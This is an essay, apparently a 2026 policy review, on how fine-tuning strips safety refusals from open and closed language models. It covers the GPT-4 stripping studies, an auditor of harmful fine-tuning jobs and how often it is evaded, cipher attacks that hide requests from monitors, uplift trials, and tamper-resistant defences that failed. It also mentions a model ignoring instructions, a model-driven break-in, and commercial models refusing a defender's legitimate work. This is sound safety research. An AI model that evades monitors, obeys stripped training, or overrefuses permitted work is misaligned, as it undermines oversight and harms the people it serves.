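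The original GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 4 of the 59 test prompts (6.8 percent), mostly borderline requests such as one for an email promoting payday loans. The fine-tuned version gave harmful answers to 56 (94.9 percent). One of the researchers judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. With so few prompts, the fine-tuned model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86 to 98 percent, but even the low end is far above the original model's rate.

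GPT-4 lost little ability. Its score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell from 82.0 to 81.3 percent, and it lost no more than three points on any of the other four tests. The altered GPT-4 remained much stronger than GPT-3.5, which scored 69.0 percent on MMLU.

Zhan and colleagues estimated that repeating their work would cost under $245, with about $180 for preparing the examples and $63 for fine-tuning. The fine-tuning figure is a guess, because OpenAI had no public price for fine-tuning GPT-4. Even so, the total is close to the $200 that Lermen and colleagues spent on the largest Llama 2 model.

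The 95 percent figure somewhat overstates how thoroughly the refusals had been removed, because the test prompts came from the same pool as the training prompts. When the researchers tried 16 harder requests, the altered GPT-4 answered ten and refused six. It answered those six only after they led it through several turns of conversation, a method that did not work on the original model.

An open model without refusals wrote the training answers that unlocked a considerably more capable closed model. People could have written such answers by hand, but the open model made them cheaper to produce. The safety of closed models with fine-tuning interfaces therefore depends to some extent on which open models are in circulation.

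### The message to policymakers

In January 2024 Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI published *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a policy brief by the seven researchers who wrote the Qi study. They said that getting around built-in safeguards was "just as easy and affordable" for closed models as for open ones. At the time, six large companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, offered fine-tuning or had announced plans to. The researchers advised policymakers to worry less about whether a model is open and more about how people use it, and to consider this before restricting open releases through export controls.

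The brief's central claim gets stronger as it goes on. Near the start, it says that fine-tuning interfaces bring closed models "closer" to open ones in risk, but by the discussion of export controls, it says they result in "the same risks". The experiments support the weaker claim. They measured how easily fine-tuning removes refusals, and the closed model did worse on that measure, since the same ten harmful examples did more damage to GPT-3.5 than to Llama 2. But the risk also depends on whether the provider notices what a customer has done and how it responds, which the study was not designed to measure.

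Henderson and colleagues partly conceded this. They thought closed models might be better suited to future defences, but companies would have to use automated tools to inspect all their customers' data. Many hospitals and banks choose open models to avoid that kind of inspection.

Gomes argued similarly in 2026 that, because fine-tuning can also strip closed models, restricting the distribution of weights would address only one route to the problem and not the underlying weakness. He assumes that most commercial providers offer fine-tuning, which was a safer assumption in 2024 than it is now. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of products it is retiring, new customers have been unable to fine-tune models through its self-serve platform since May 7, 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. OpenAI gives no reason, so the change may have nothing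 to do with safety, but it closes the route that Qi's and Zhan's teams used.

By contrast, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash, a closed model, as generally available from November 20, 2026. Whether a customer can retrain a closed model therefore depends on the company, and it can change with a few months' notice.

### What a provider can do that a publisher of weights cannot

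The provider of a closed model can reject a customer's training examples, monitor how the customer uses the altered model, fix reported weaknesses, and close the account. NTIA cited some of these powers when it argued that the gap between open and closed models depends on how well providers protect their interfaces. According to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Anthropic uses automated systems to screen requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or work on biological weapons, and it can shut down accounts.

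OpenAI was able to fix part of the weakness that the GPT-4 experiment exposed. After Zhan and colleagues reported their results, OpenAI began to filter some harmful prompts, though the researchers' training examples still got through when they published. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023) reports that by December 2023 the filter blocked those examples, but other training data still passed and removed GPT-4's safeguards. Meta could not have made even this partial fix to Llama 2, because a set of examples that stripped the model's safeguards in 2023 will still strip them from the same files today.

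A provider can also retire a model. OpenAI scheduled its fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 for removal on October 23, 2026, as part of a routine retirement of old models. Any stripped versions that customers still had were due to disappear with them, unlike the stripped copies of Llama 2.

Those customers also never received a model file they could share. Someone who wanted a stripped GPT-4 had to repeat the work under their own account, or borrow access from a person whose account OpenAI could close. With an open model, one person can do the work and everyone else can download the result. Refusal rates do not measure this difference, though it may well be the largest practical one between open and closed models.

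### How many harmful jobs a provider would catch

Most of these powers are useless if the provider doesn't notice anything wrong. Research from 2025 suggests that simple checks often miss harmful fine-tuning. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning through moderated interfaces could still remove refusals from closed models made by several major developers, and concludes that refusal safeguards in such models "are illusory".

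Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested a more thorough check. They had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, inspect each fine-tuned model before the customer could use it. This auditor could read the training examples, query both the original and the fine-tuned model, and run a test of 330 harmful requests. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

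The team tested the auditor on eight harmful fine-tuned models and five harmless ones, all of which it had made from OpenAI models through OpenAI's own interface. The harmful ones had got past the existing defences. A filter that reads training examples one at a time would not have caught any of the eight, because each example looked harmless on its own. Some of the altered models behaved normally unless the user phrased a request in a particular way, so the auditor did better when it could adapt its test to what the training examples had taught.

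| What the auditor could use | Harmful jobs caught at 1% false alarms | At 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training examples | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training examples, questions to both models | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus an adapted test | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools, including summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

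A detection rate of 56 percent is a real improvement on a filter that finds nothing, but it is sensitive to a single false alarm. The auditor examined each of the 13 models 20 times, and only five of the models were harmless, so a 1 percent false-alarm rate means one mistaken audit out of 100. If the provider tolerates no false alarms, the auditor with all its tools catches only 6.2 percent of the harmful jobs. Some of the false alarms were arguably not mistakes, since harmless fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals.

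If a provider received 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, ten of them harmful, the auditor at the 56 percent setting would flag five or six of the harmful jobs and about 100 innocent ones. Employees could reasonably review that many by hand. Repeated attempts are a bigger problem. If each attempt had an independent 56 percent chance of detection, someone who tried three times would have an 82 percent chance of getting at least one job through. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and a provider could make the next attempt harder by closing the account after the first detection, but it would have to recognise the same person under a new name.

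A provider can also look for misuse after the customer starts using the model. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) deals with customers who teach a model a secret code so that their requests and its answers look harmless to a human reader. The researchers trained a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise harmful requests from the model's internal activity. The probe was more than 99 percent accurate, even on kinds of code that were not in its training data, and had a low to moderate rate of false alarms.

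That is much better than 56 percent, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable. The probe's result covers one type of attack, while the auditor's covers several, including that one. The researchers had not tested the probe against a newer way of hiding information in a model's choice of words. Still, a provider could run both checks, one before the customer gets the model and one on every request afterwards.

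A probe of this sort would technically work on an open model too, but the person running the model would have to install the probe and leave it on, which someone who had just removed the refusals is unlikely to do. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* therefore treats fine-tuning interfaces as "a narrower attack surface" than open weights.

Both studies had co-authors at Anthropic and tested research prototypes. They show what a careful provider could achieve, but not what OpenAI, Google or anyone else catches in practice. The eight models in the audit study show that in 2025 OpenAI's interface let through attacks that researchers had already published.

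### GLM-5.3 and Claude

Anthropic published the most recent comparison of an open model's safeguards with a closed model's. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, and past those of Claude models in none. Anthropic chose the tests and sells Claude in competition with Z.ai.

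CAISI, which has no commercial interest in the result, had described the performance of Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, on safeguards and security as "mixed", a milder verdict than Anthropic's but on an older model. The direction of Anthropic's result is plausible, but its size is harder to interpret because an open developer can put more or less effort into safety training. Fasano and colleagues themselves call GLM-5.3's safeguards "lax", which criticizes Z.ai's work as much as open release. A more careful company might have published a model that resisted the simple techniques, but people with the weights could still have removed its refusals by fine-tuning.

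Anthropic also screens requests to Claude automatically. If "safeguarded" included that screening, the tests compared GLM-5.3 on its own with Claude plus the screening. That is a fair comparison of what an attacker would face, but it would not show that Claude's own refusals are any tougher than GLM-5.3's.

### The model or the service around it

Where researchers have been able to retrain closed models, they have found refusals no harder to remove than in open ones. Removing them took fewer examples for GPT-3.5 than for Llama 2, and cost about the same for GPT-4 as for the largest Llama 2. OpenAI, a leading developer of closed models, also succeeded when it tried to remove the safety training from its own open-weight model, gpt-oss. If someone stole the weights of a current closed model, there is little reason to expect its refusals to be harder to remove than those of Llama or Qwen.

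So the advantage of closed models lies mostly in the service through which they are offered. Anthropic varies the restrictions on the same models by customer. For example, a Google Cloud programme lets verified organisations use several Claude models for defensive security work with the default restrictions lifted. This suggests that at least some of those restrictions are separate from the models' basic training.

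Z.ai also had this kind of control briefly. Axios reports that the company planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. It then published the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations be registered for as long as they use the models most capable of hacking.

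The size of the advantage depends on how the provider uses its control. In 2023, when OpenAI offered fine-tuning with weak checks, a determined customer could remove a closed model's refusals about as cheaply as an open model's, though OpenAI could still withdraw the altered model. A provider that offers no fine-tuning blocks this method and leaves attackers with jailbreaks. Between these extremes, the best available figure comes from an experimental auditor that caught a little over half of the harmful fine-tuning jobs. Nobody seems to have given the same attackers an open and a closed model of equal ability and measured how far they got before the closed provider stopped them, so any single number for the difference would be a guess.

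## Whether a stripped model adds to real-world harm

A model that answers every request is dangerous only if its answers help someone do harm. Wrong instructions for growing a virus add nothing to the danger, and a summary of a textbook adds very little. The safety-removal experiments did not settle whether the answers help, so NTIA needed other evidence for its 2024 statement that no model at the time, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. Researchers have since run better tests, and open models have become far more capable.

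### How researchers measure uplift

Uplift is how much a model increases a person's ability to do harm beyond what they could do without it. The most direct way to measure it is a randomised trial. Researchers give two groups the same task, let both use the internet but only one use a model, and compare how many people in each group succeed. Asking volunteers to make a weapon would be unethical, so the task is harmless work that needs similar skills.

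A trial of safety removal would need separate groups using the intact model, the same model without its refusals, and the best model available before the release. Comparing the stripped model with the intact one would show how much the refusals had limited what people could do. Comparing it with the best alternative would show what the release added, at least for the task tested. No published trial seems to have had this design.

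Trials with people are slow and expensive, so most of the evidence comes from testing models alone, with exam questions or simulated tasks. A high score in biology shows that a model has relevant knowledge, but a beginner might still fail to use it. In hacking, these tests come closer to measuring harm, because an AI agent can carry out much of an attack without a skilled person.

### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

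In the January 2024 RAND study that NTIA cited, teams of researchers played attackers planning a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. Experts found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. The study was reasonable evidence about the models of 2023, but it did not compare stripped models with intact ones and involved no laboratory work.

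In its August 2025 test of gpt-oss, OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing. It then went further than the five fine-tuning studies by trying to make the model better at dangerous tasks, as an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars might do. For biology, the company trained the model to search the web and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols with deliberate mistakes to find.

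Refusals can make a model score far below its ability, as one test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* shows. The test required long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every time, while the altered version scored higher than OpenAI's approximate figure of 20 percent for human experts. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

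OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its threshold for "High" biological risk. A model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the rest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran further tests with OpenAI and found the two models about level on average. It also scored gpt-oss 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1, an open model, when R1 could search the web.

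In OpenAI's comparison with existing open models, at least one scored about as well on most biology tests as gpt-oss did before the harmful training. OpenAI concluded that the release might slightly increase what open models could do in biology, and this conclusion helped it decide to publish the weights.

The comparison probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not give the rival models the same harmful training. But OpenAI may also have underestimated what gpt-oss could do. OpenAI's specialist training sets were small, its tools were basic, and a determined attacker might have found better material. OpenAI was also judging its own product. And o3 was no longer its most worrying model, since the company was already treating ChatGPT Agent, released the month before, as "High" in biology.

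OpenAI tested a model by itself, whereas *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of what people could do with one. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to a group that could use only the internet.

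Participants got goals but no instructions. The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Together, these tasks simulate the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people in the model group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed all three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

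The model group did better on some narrower measures. In cell culture, 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

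Few people finished in either group, so the trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the model group to succeed. With the numbers they got, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is compatible with anything from a three-quarters cut in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. A later analysis that pooled the tasks put the likely effect at about 1.4 times for a typical task, but it also could not rule out that the models had no effect.

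| Test | What the researchers compared | Result | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, January 2024 | Attack plans made with and without a model | No significant difference | No comparison with stripped models |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Altered gpt-oss with o3 and three open models | Below o3 on most tests, slightly ahead of the open models | Refusals removed |
| Hong and colleagues, February 2026 | Novices' laboratory work with and without closed models | 5.2% and 6.6% completed the core tasks | Filters off, trained refusals apparently still in place |

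The models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous questions and answers, so the trial came closer to the conditions of an open model than most studies of closed models do. But switching off a filter does not retrain the model, so participants may still have met refusals. The trial also left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

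Nobody has published a comparable trial with the open models of 2026. In July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than the American models tested. CAISI scored the answers for compliance and detail, not accuracy, so its results have the same limitation as the early refusal tests. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks, even though they could have harmful uses.

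### Hacking, where models seldom refuse

The evidence on hacking is much more recent. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. The model has to turn each flaw into as powerful an attack as it can. GLM-5.2 achieved 21 percent of the possible results, compared with 38 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders. Across all its hacking tests, CAISI put GLM-5.2 about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier.

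CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place. The model refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, even when the testers used a public jailbreak. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, it never refused. CAISI says that people can remove an open model's refusals by abliteration, but it cites no experiment for this. It treats its own results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

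That bound may be close to the truth for hacking, because there were few refusals to remove. OpenAI similarly found that the original gpt-oss model never refused on its hacking tests, so training it not to refuse brought no meaningful benefit. Further training on 264 hacking puzzles barely improved its results. Most of its failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too early. No version of the model completed a simulated network attack without hints.

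A likely reason for the lack of refusals is that attackers and security engineers ask for much the same work, so a model that refused it all would be useless for defence. The safety-removal experiments therefore have little to do with the hacking risk of current open models. Releasing the weights still matters, because no provider can then monitor what people do or close their accounts.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published its first comparison of how well open and closed models hack, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The institute also had models attack simulated networks, including one with about 20 machines and a 32-step route through them that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model that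 was almost seven months older.

Safeguards hardly affected the British tests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a few of the short tasks, and the testers asked again until it complied. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so success in them does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

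Open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a long run against a simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who can afford many attempts may not need the best model, although repeated failures on a live system could alert its owner.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. Fasano and colleagues date CAISI's assessment of it to September 17. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the US government called the model the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it trailed the leading American systems by about four months.

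Other tests of GLM-5.3 differ on how close it came to closed models. In Anthropic's tests, it produced a working attack in 12 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for Anthropic's own Mythos. Irregular, an AI security company, tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar test. Like the British results, these suggest that open models are closer to the best closed ones at individual hacking skills than at sustaining a long attack.

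GLM-5.3 did not refuse any of Irregular's offensive tasks. Irregular also found that it repeatedly reproduced code from memory after the testers had told it not to. Memorized solutions can inflate a model's scores on tasks with published answers, making it appear better at hacking than it is.

The most worrying result is closer to real crime and involves security fixes for Firefox. The browser's developers publish the code for a fix before the update reaches users, so an attacker can study the code to find a flaw that users cannot yet patch. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim.

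### What a lag of a few months means

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones depend on what researchers measure and when. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on an index of hacking tests that the research group Epoch AI maintains. On Epoch AI's broader index of AI ability, open models lagged by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from a different general index. That lag was 64 days when the model's weights came out on November 4, and it grew because time passed without a better open model.

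| Estimate | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| CAISI, September 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

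When open models lag closed ones by only a short time, people who defend open release can argue that a new open model adds little marginal risk, with closed models included in the baseline. For example, if a closed model could already do certain things in February, an open model that does them in June does not introduce a new ability.

The argument that an open model adds little harm when an equally good closed model already exists works only if attackers could use the closed model. Suppose that a provider's monitoring stops half of the people who try to hack with its closed model. If an equally good open model is released, those people can use it instead. The release would then add the harm that the monitoring had been preventing, whether the closed model came out four months or four years earlier. The release would add almost no harm if the monitoring had been stopping very few people.

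Most attackers could not use Mythos Preview, a closed model. Anthropic gave it to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. For an ordinary criminal, the relevant comparison for GLM-5.3 was therefore whatever weaker model they could get, even though a closed model of roughly similar skill already existed.

The same short lag leaves defenders little time. AISI calls it a preparation time, during which people with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Four to seven months might well be enough for a software company to repair its own product, but a hospital that depends on old equipment may not manage to replace it in that time. The lag also helps only if defenders have access to the closed model, know what to look for and get their repairs to users. The Firefox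 result shows that attackers can sometimes exploit the last step.

Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that powerful hacking abilities can no longer be restricted to people with good intentions. He attributes the same view to the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. They are right that if an open developer soon catches up, withholding a model from the public only delays the spread of its abilities. But their claim goes a little too far, because a head start of a few months can still be valuable.

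For now, the size of the strongest open models limits who can run them. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion weights, so most people would have to rent servers, and the server company might notice a crime. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched the best AI systems within a year or less. If that continues, people will be able to run a model with abilities like GLM-5.3's at home soon after those abilities appear in a data centre.

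### Documented misuse

The strongest evidence of real harm concerns sexual images made by image generators rather than language models. In the study of offenders' forums that Kapoor and colleagues judged complete, the researchers observed the harm directly and identified the model as Stable Diffusion. Removable safeguards mattered in this case because users could delete the model's safety filter, but the five fine-tuning studies do not cover image generators.

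There is little public evidence on whether stripped language models add to real-world harm. NTIA's best example, the news report about criminals using Llama 2, is weak because NTIA itself wavered on whether the model had helped them. OpenAI's gpt-oss paper warns that attackers may alter open models and cites a 2023 study of FraudGPT and WormGPT, chatbots marketed to criminals. The trade in such tools shows that criminals want them, but not that they work better than an ordinary chatbot given a carefully worded request.

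The better-documented cases of misuse involve closed models, including those of the state-linked hackers whom OpenAI and Microsoft caught. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* mentions two Anthropic reports of people using AI to run hacking operations, one of them an espionage campaign. These reports are fairly strong evidence of misuse because the companies could see what their customers did. But the companies could see only their own customers, so the reports cannot show how often criminals use open models instead. When someone runs a stripped model on their own computer, there is no provider to report it, and an investigator may find only the phishing email or the stolen data.

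No public report seems to describe a serious attack that would have failed without a stripped language model. This absence is weak evidence that open models are safe. It is still some evidence, because police seize computers and criminals boast, so a wave of major crimes that depended on stripped models would probably have left some trace by now.

Saxe argues that this could change. The criminal economy depends on many people doing different jobs, and a privately run agent could help with most of them, including breaking into a network and staying there. A single hacker might direct a team of agents and check on them occasionally. Saxe works on the problem and the forecast is plausible, but it does not document an actual crime.

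### Hugging Face's defence

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, to investigate the break-in by an OpenAI model. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that the attacker had reached some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several of its passwords and keys. To analyse the records of the attack, the company had to send a model real attack commands and malicious code. The commercial models blocked these requests because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker.

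Hugging Face could run GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure, so the sensitive records did not have to leave the company. The company apparently used the ordinary version. The model's weak refusals, which worried CAISI, made it useful in an emergency. A stripped model might have worked just as well.

The account comes from Hugging Face, which hosts open models and benefits when people value them. There is no particular reason to doubt it, though it is hard to generalise from one incident. The blocked requests also show a fault in how the closed providers arranged access. Some now lift restrictions for verified security teams, and a company that had registered beforehand might not have needed an open model. But a small firm under attack may not have registered, and it can download an open model immediately.

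OpenAI keeps the weights of its best models private, but that did not prevent this attack, and open weights helped with the response. A rule against strong open models would have taken away the defender's tool without affecting the attacker.

### NTIA's finding in December 2026

In biology, NTIA's finding still agrees with the only large laboratory trial, but that trial used models from the summer of 2025. By Raschka's measure, the best open model of December 2026 has about the same general ability as a closed model from the start of September 2026, so it is roughly a year ahead of anything the participants used. OpenAI stopped ruling out meaningful help for novices when it began to treat ChatGPT Agent as "High". Nobody has shown whether today's open models, with their refusals removed, help a beginner make a biological weapon, and NTIA's finding is too old to justify releasing them.

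None of these studies measured uplift for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Apart from the general improvement in models, there is no new evidence for or against NTIA's finding on these weapons. For nuclear weapons in particular, obtaining materials remains a serious obstacle that a model without refusals cannot remove.

NTIA called the marginal risk in hacking unclear, but that description is now out of date. A model that can turn a security fix into a working attack for $1,000 gives an unskilled person far more help than a search engine does. Researchers have not run a trial that compares hackers with and without GLM-5.3, so the size of the uplift is unknown. Most of the uplift does not come from safety removal, since the unaltered model can already produce such attacks. Refusals seem to matter more in biology, where removing them raised gpt-oss's score on one test from zero to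 above the expert figure.

NTIA found in 2024 that open models had already increased the harm from sexual abuse imagery, and nothing published since gives a reason to withdraw that finding.

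## Whether safeguards can be made to survive release

The experiments showed that people can remove the safeguards that developers actually used. The claim that this weakness is inherent goes further, and is true only if no training method can make safeguards hold. Since at least 2022, researchers have been looking for a method that provides tamper resistance, the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights.

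Nobody expects a defence to resist retraining completely, because someone with enough computing power and examples can retrain any model or, in the extreme case, discard the weights and start again. Casper and colleagues therefore hope only for defences that make harmful retraining "sufficiently onerous". The important measures of a defence are how much it adds to the attacker's costs, which were under $200 for the largest Llama 2, and how much it reduces the model's abilities.

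### Making harmful retraining expensive

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, set out the goal almost a year before the fine-tuning studies appeared. They compared an attacker who starts from the released model with one who starts from an untrained model, when both have the same examples and try many training settings:

advantage = best score from the released model − best score from an untrained model

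The advantage should stay high for useful tasks but be zero or less for harmful ones, so that an attacker would do no worse by starting from scratch.

The method simulates the attack during training. In each round, a program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for a few steps and measures how well the copy performs it. The program then adjusts the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would have been less effective. It also trains the model on a useful task, because otherwise the easiest way to defeat the attack would be to ruin the model.

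The test used a very small language model and a set of professional biographies. The aim was to let the model recognise a person's profession but block it from being trained to recognise their gender, a task that stood in for a government's use of software to pick out members of a group. Attackers could train for up to 1,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights) and try 50 combinations of settings, but they did about as badly at recognising gender as they would have with an untrained model. The model could still recognise professions. A simpler method, which tried to erase the information about gender without rehearsing any fine-tuning, did not hinder the attackers.

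This kind of defence requires the developer to know the harmful task in advance and have examples of it. It also cannot make a task harder to learn than it is for an untrained model. In the original biographies, an untrained model learned to recognise gender with over 90 percent accuracy from just ten examples, so a pretrained model had little advantage to remove until the team replaced every pronoun with "they".

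### Rehearsed attacks on Llama 3

NTIA remarked in July 2024 that little was known about safeguards of this kind. A month later, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the idea to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Their method, TAR, begins with unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose knowledge it already has. Whenever the model reads text on a hazardous subject, this training pushes its internal state towards random noise. Then come 750 rounds of rehearsed attacks. In each round the program tries to make this sum as small as possible:

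λ × (success of the rehearsed attack) + (damage to other abilities)

The team set λ to 3 or 4, depending on the subject. The choice of how to measure the attack's success was crucial. When training maximized the attacker's errors, the model learned to disrupt the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the attacker soon recovered. Maximizing the attacked model's uncertainty about its next word worked throughout the simulated attack.

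Tamirisa's team then tried up to 26 different attacks, most of them 500 steps long. They scored the model on multiple-choice questions about subjects close to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, where guessing gets 25 percent right. Llama 3 got 70.5 percent of the biology questions right without protection. A standard unlearning method called RMU cut that to 31.2 percent, but the average rose back to 64.9 percent after the attacks, so RMU had mostly hidden the knowledge. With TAR, the score was 28.1 percent before the attacks and 35.2 percent after them. On the chemistry and cyber questions, it stayed within four points of guessing.

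TAR substantially reduced accuracy on other subjects, by 10.6 points on average and from 67.3 to 54.7 percent in the model protected against biology questions. It also did little to protect refusals, the safeguard that the five fine-tuning studies had removed. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks worked on the protected model 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 72.5 percent for ordinary Llama 3. The protected model's conversation score also fell, from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

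A defence called RepNoise seemed to protect refusals much better, with little loss of general ability. It pushes the model's internal state towards noise when the model processes harmful questions and answers. *Representation Noising* (2024) reports that a protected 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 still refused over 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Its score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell from 46 to 45 percent. If this result had held up, it would already have been wrong to call the problem "inherent" in the case of refusals.

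### How the claims failed

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) retested the published RepNoise and TAR models against the kind of attack each defence was supposed to withstand, and found that the protection did not hold up. The original RepNoise test had presented the fine-tuning examples in the same order every time. When Qi's team shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times, with the same model, code and settings, the defence failed.

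Random variation was enough to defeat TAR too. Results also changed drastically when the team used a different program to run the same fine-tuning, varied the training settings slightly, or changed the format of the test questions. They also found that unlearning methods often leave the supposedly removed information in the model, where it is easy to recover.

Tamirisa's team has since narrowed its claim from resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, in the version that Qi's team examined, to resistance to hundreds. In the revised paper, it thanks Qi and several co-authors for discussions. Qi's team thinks such defences may still make attacks harder for some attackers. The durability study is unlikely to stem from hostility to such defences in general, since its last-named author, Peter Henderson, led the work on self-destructing models.

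Later work supports the same conclusion. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports harmfulness scores of 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9 from three runs of the same attack on RepNoise that differed only in their random starting point. Scores for a newer defence, BECON, varied much less, from 24.6 to 27.5. The average for RepNoise is 32.3, but an attacker can run the attack three times and keep the model that scored 44.4. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) extended the durability study from two defences to six and found that the defences weaken as fine-tuning continues.

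### Leaving the knowledge out

All of these defences try to suppress something the model has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to keep the model from learning it. The team, mostly from EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats.

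The filter had to use little computing because the training text ran to 550 billion tokens. The team used a language model to list suspicious terms from 24,453 scientific documents. A simple search then passed every document that contained fewer than two of these terms, which was more than 90 percent of the documents. In the strictest version, the team removed all the rest. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training, and the team kept those it judged harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

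The filtered models knew much less about the hazardous topics and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. When the team fine-tuned them on the material that had been filtered out, for 10,000 steps or 305 million tokens, they still substantially resisted learning it. The earlier defences that the team tested failed more than ten times sooner. Fine-tuning on harmless data quickly undid one of those defences, but it did not give the filtered models the hazardous knowledge.

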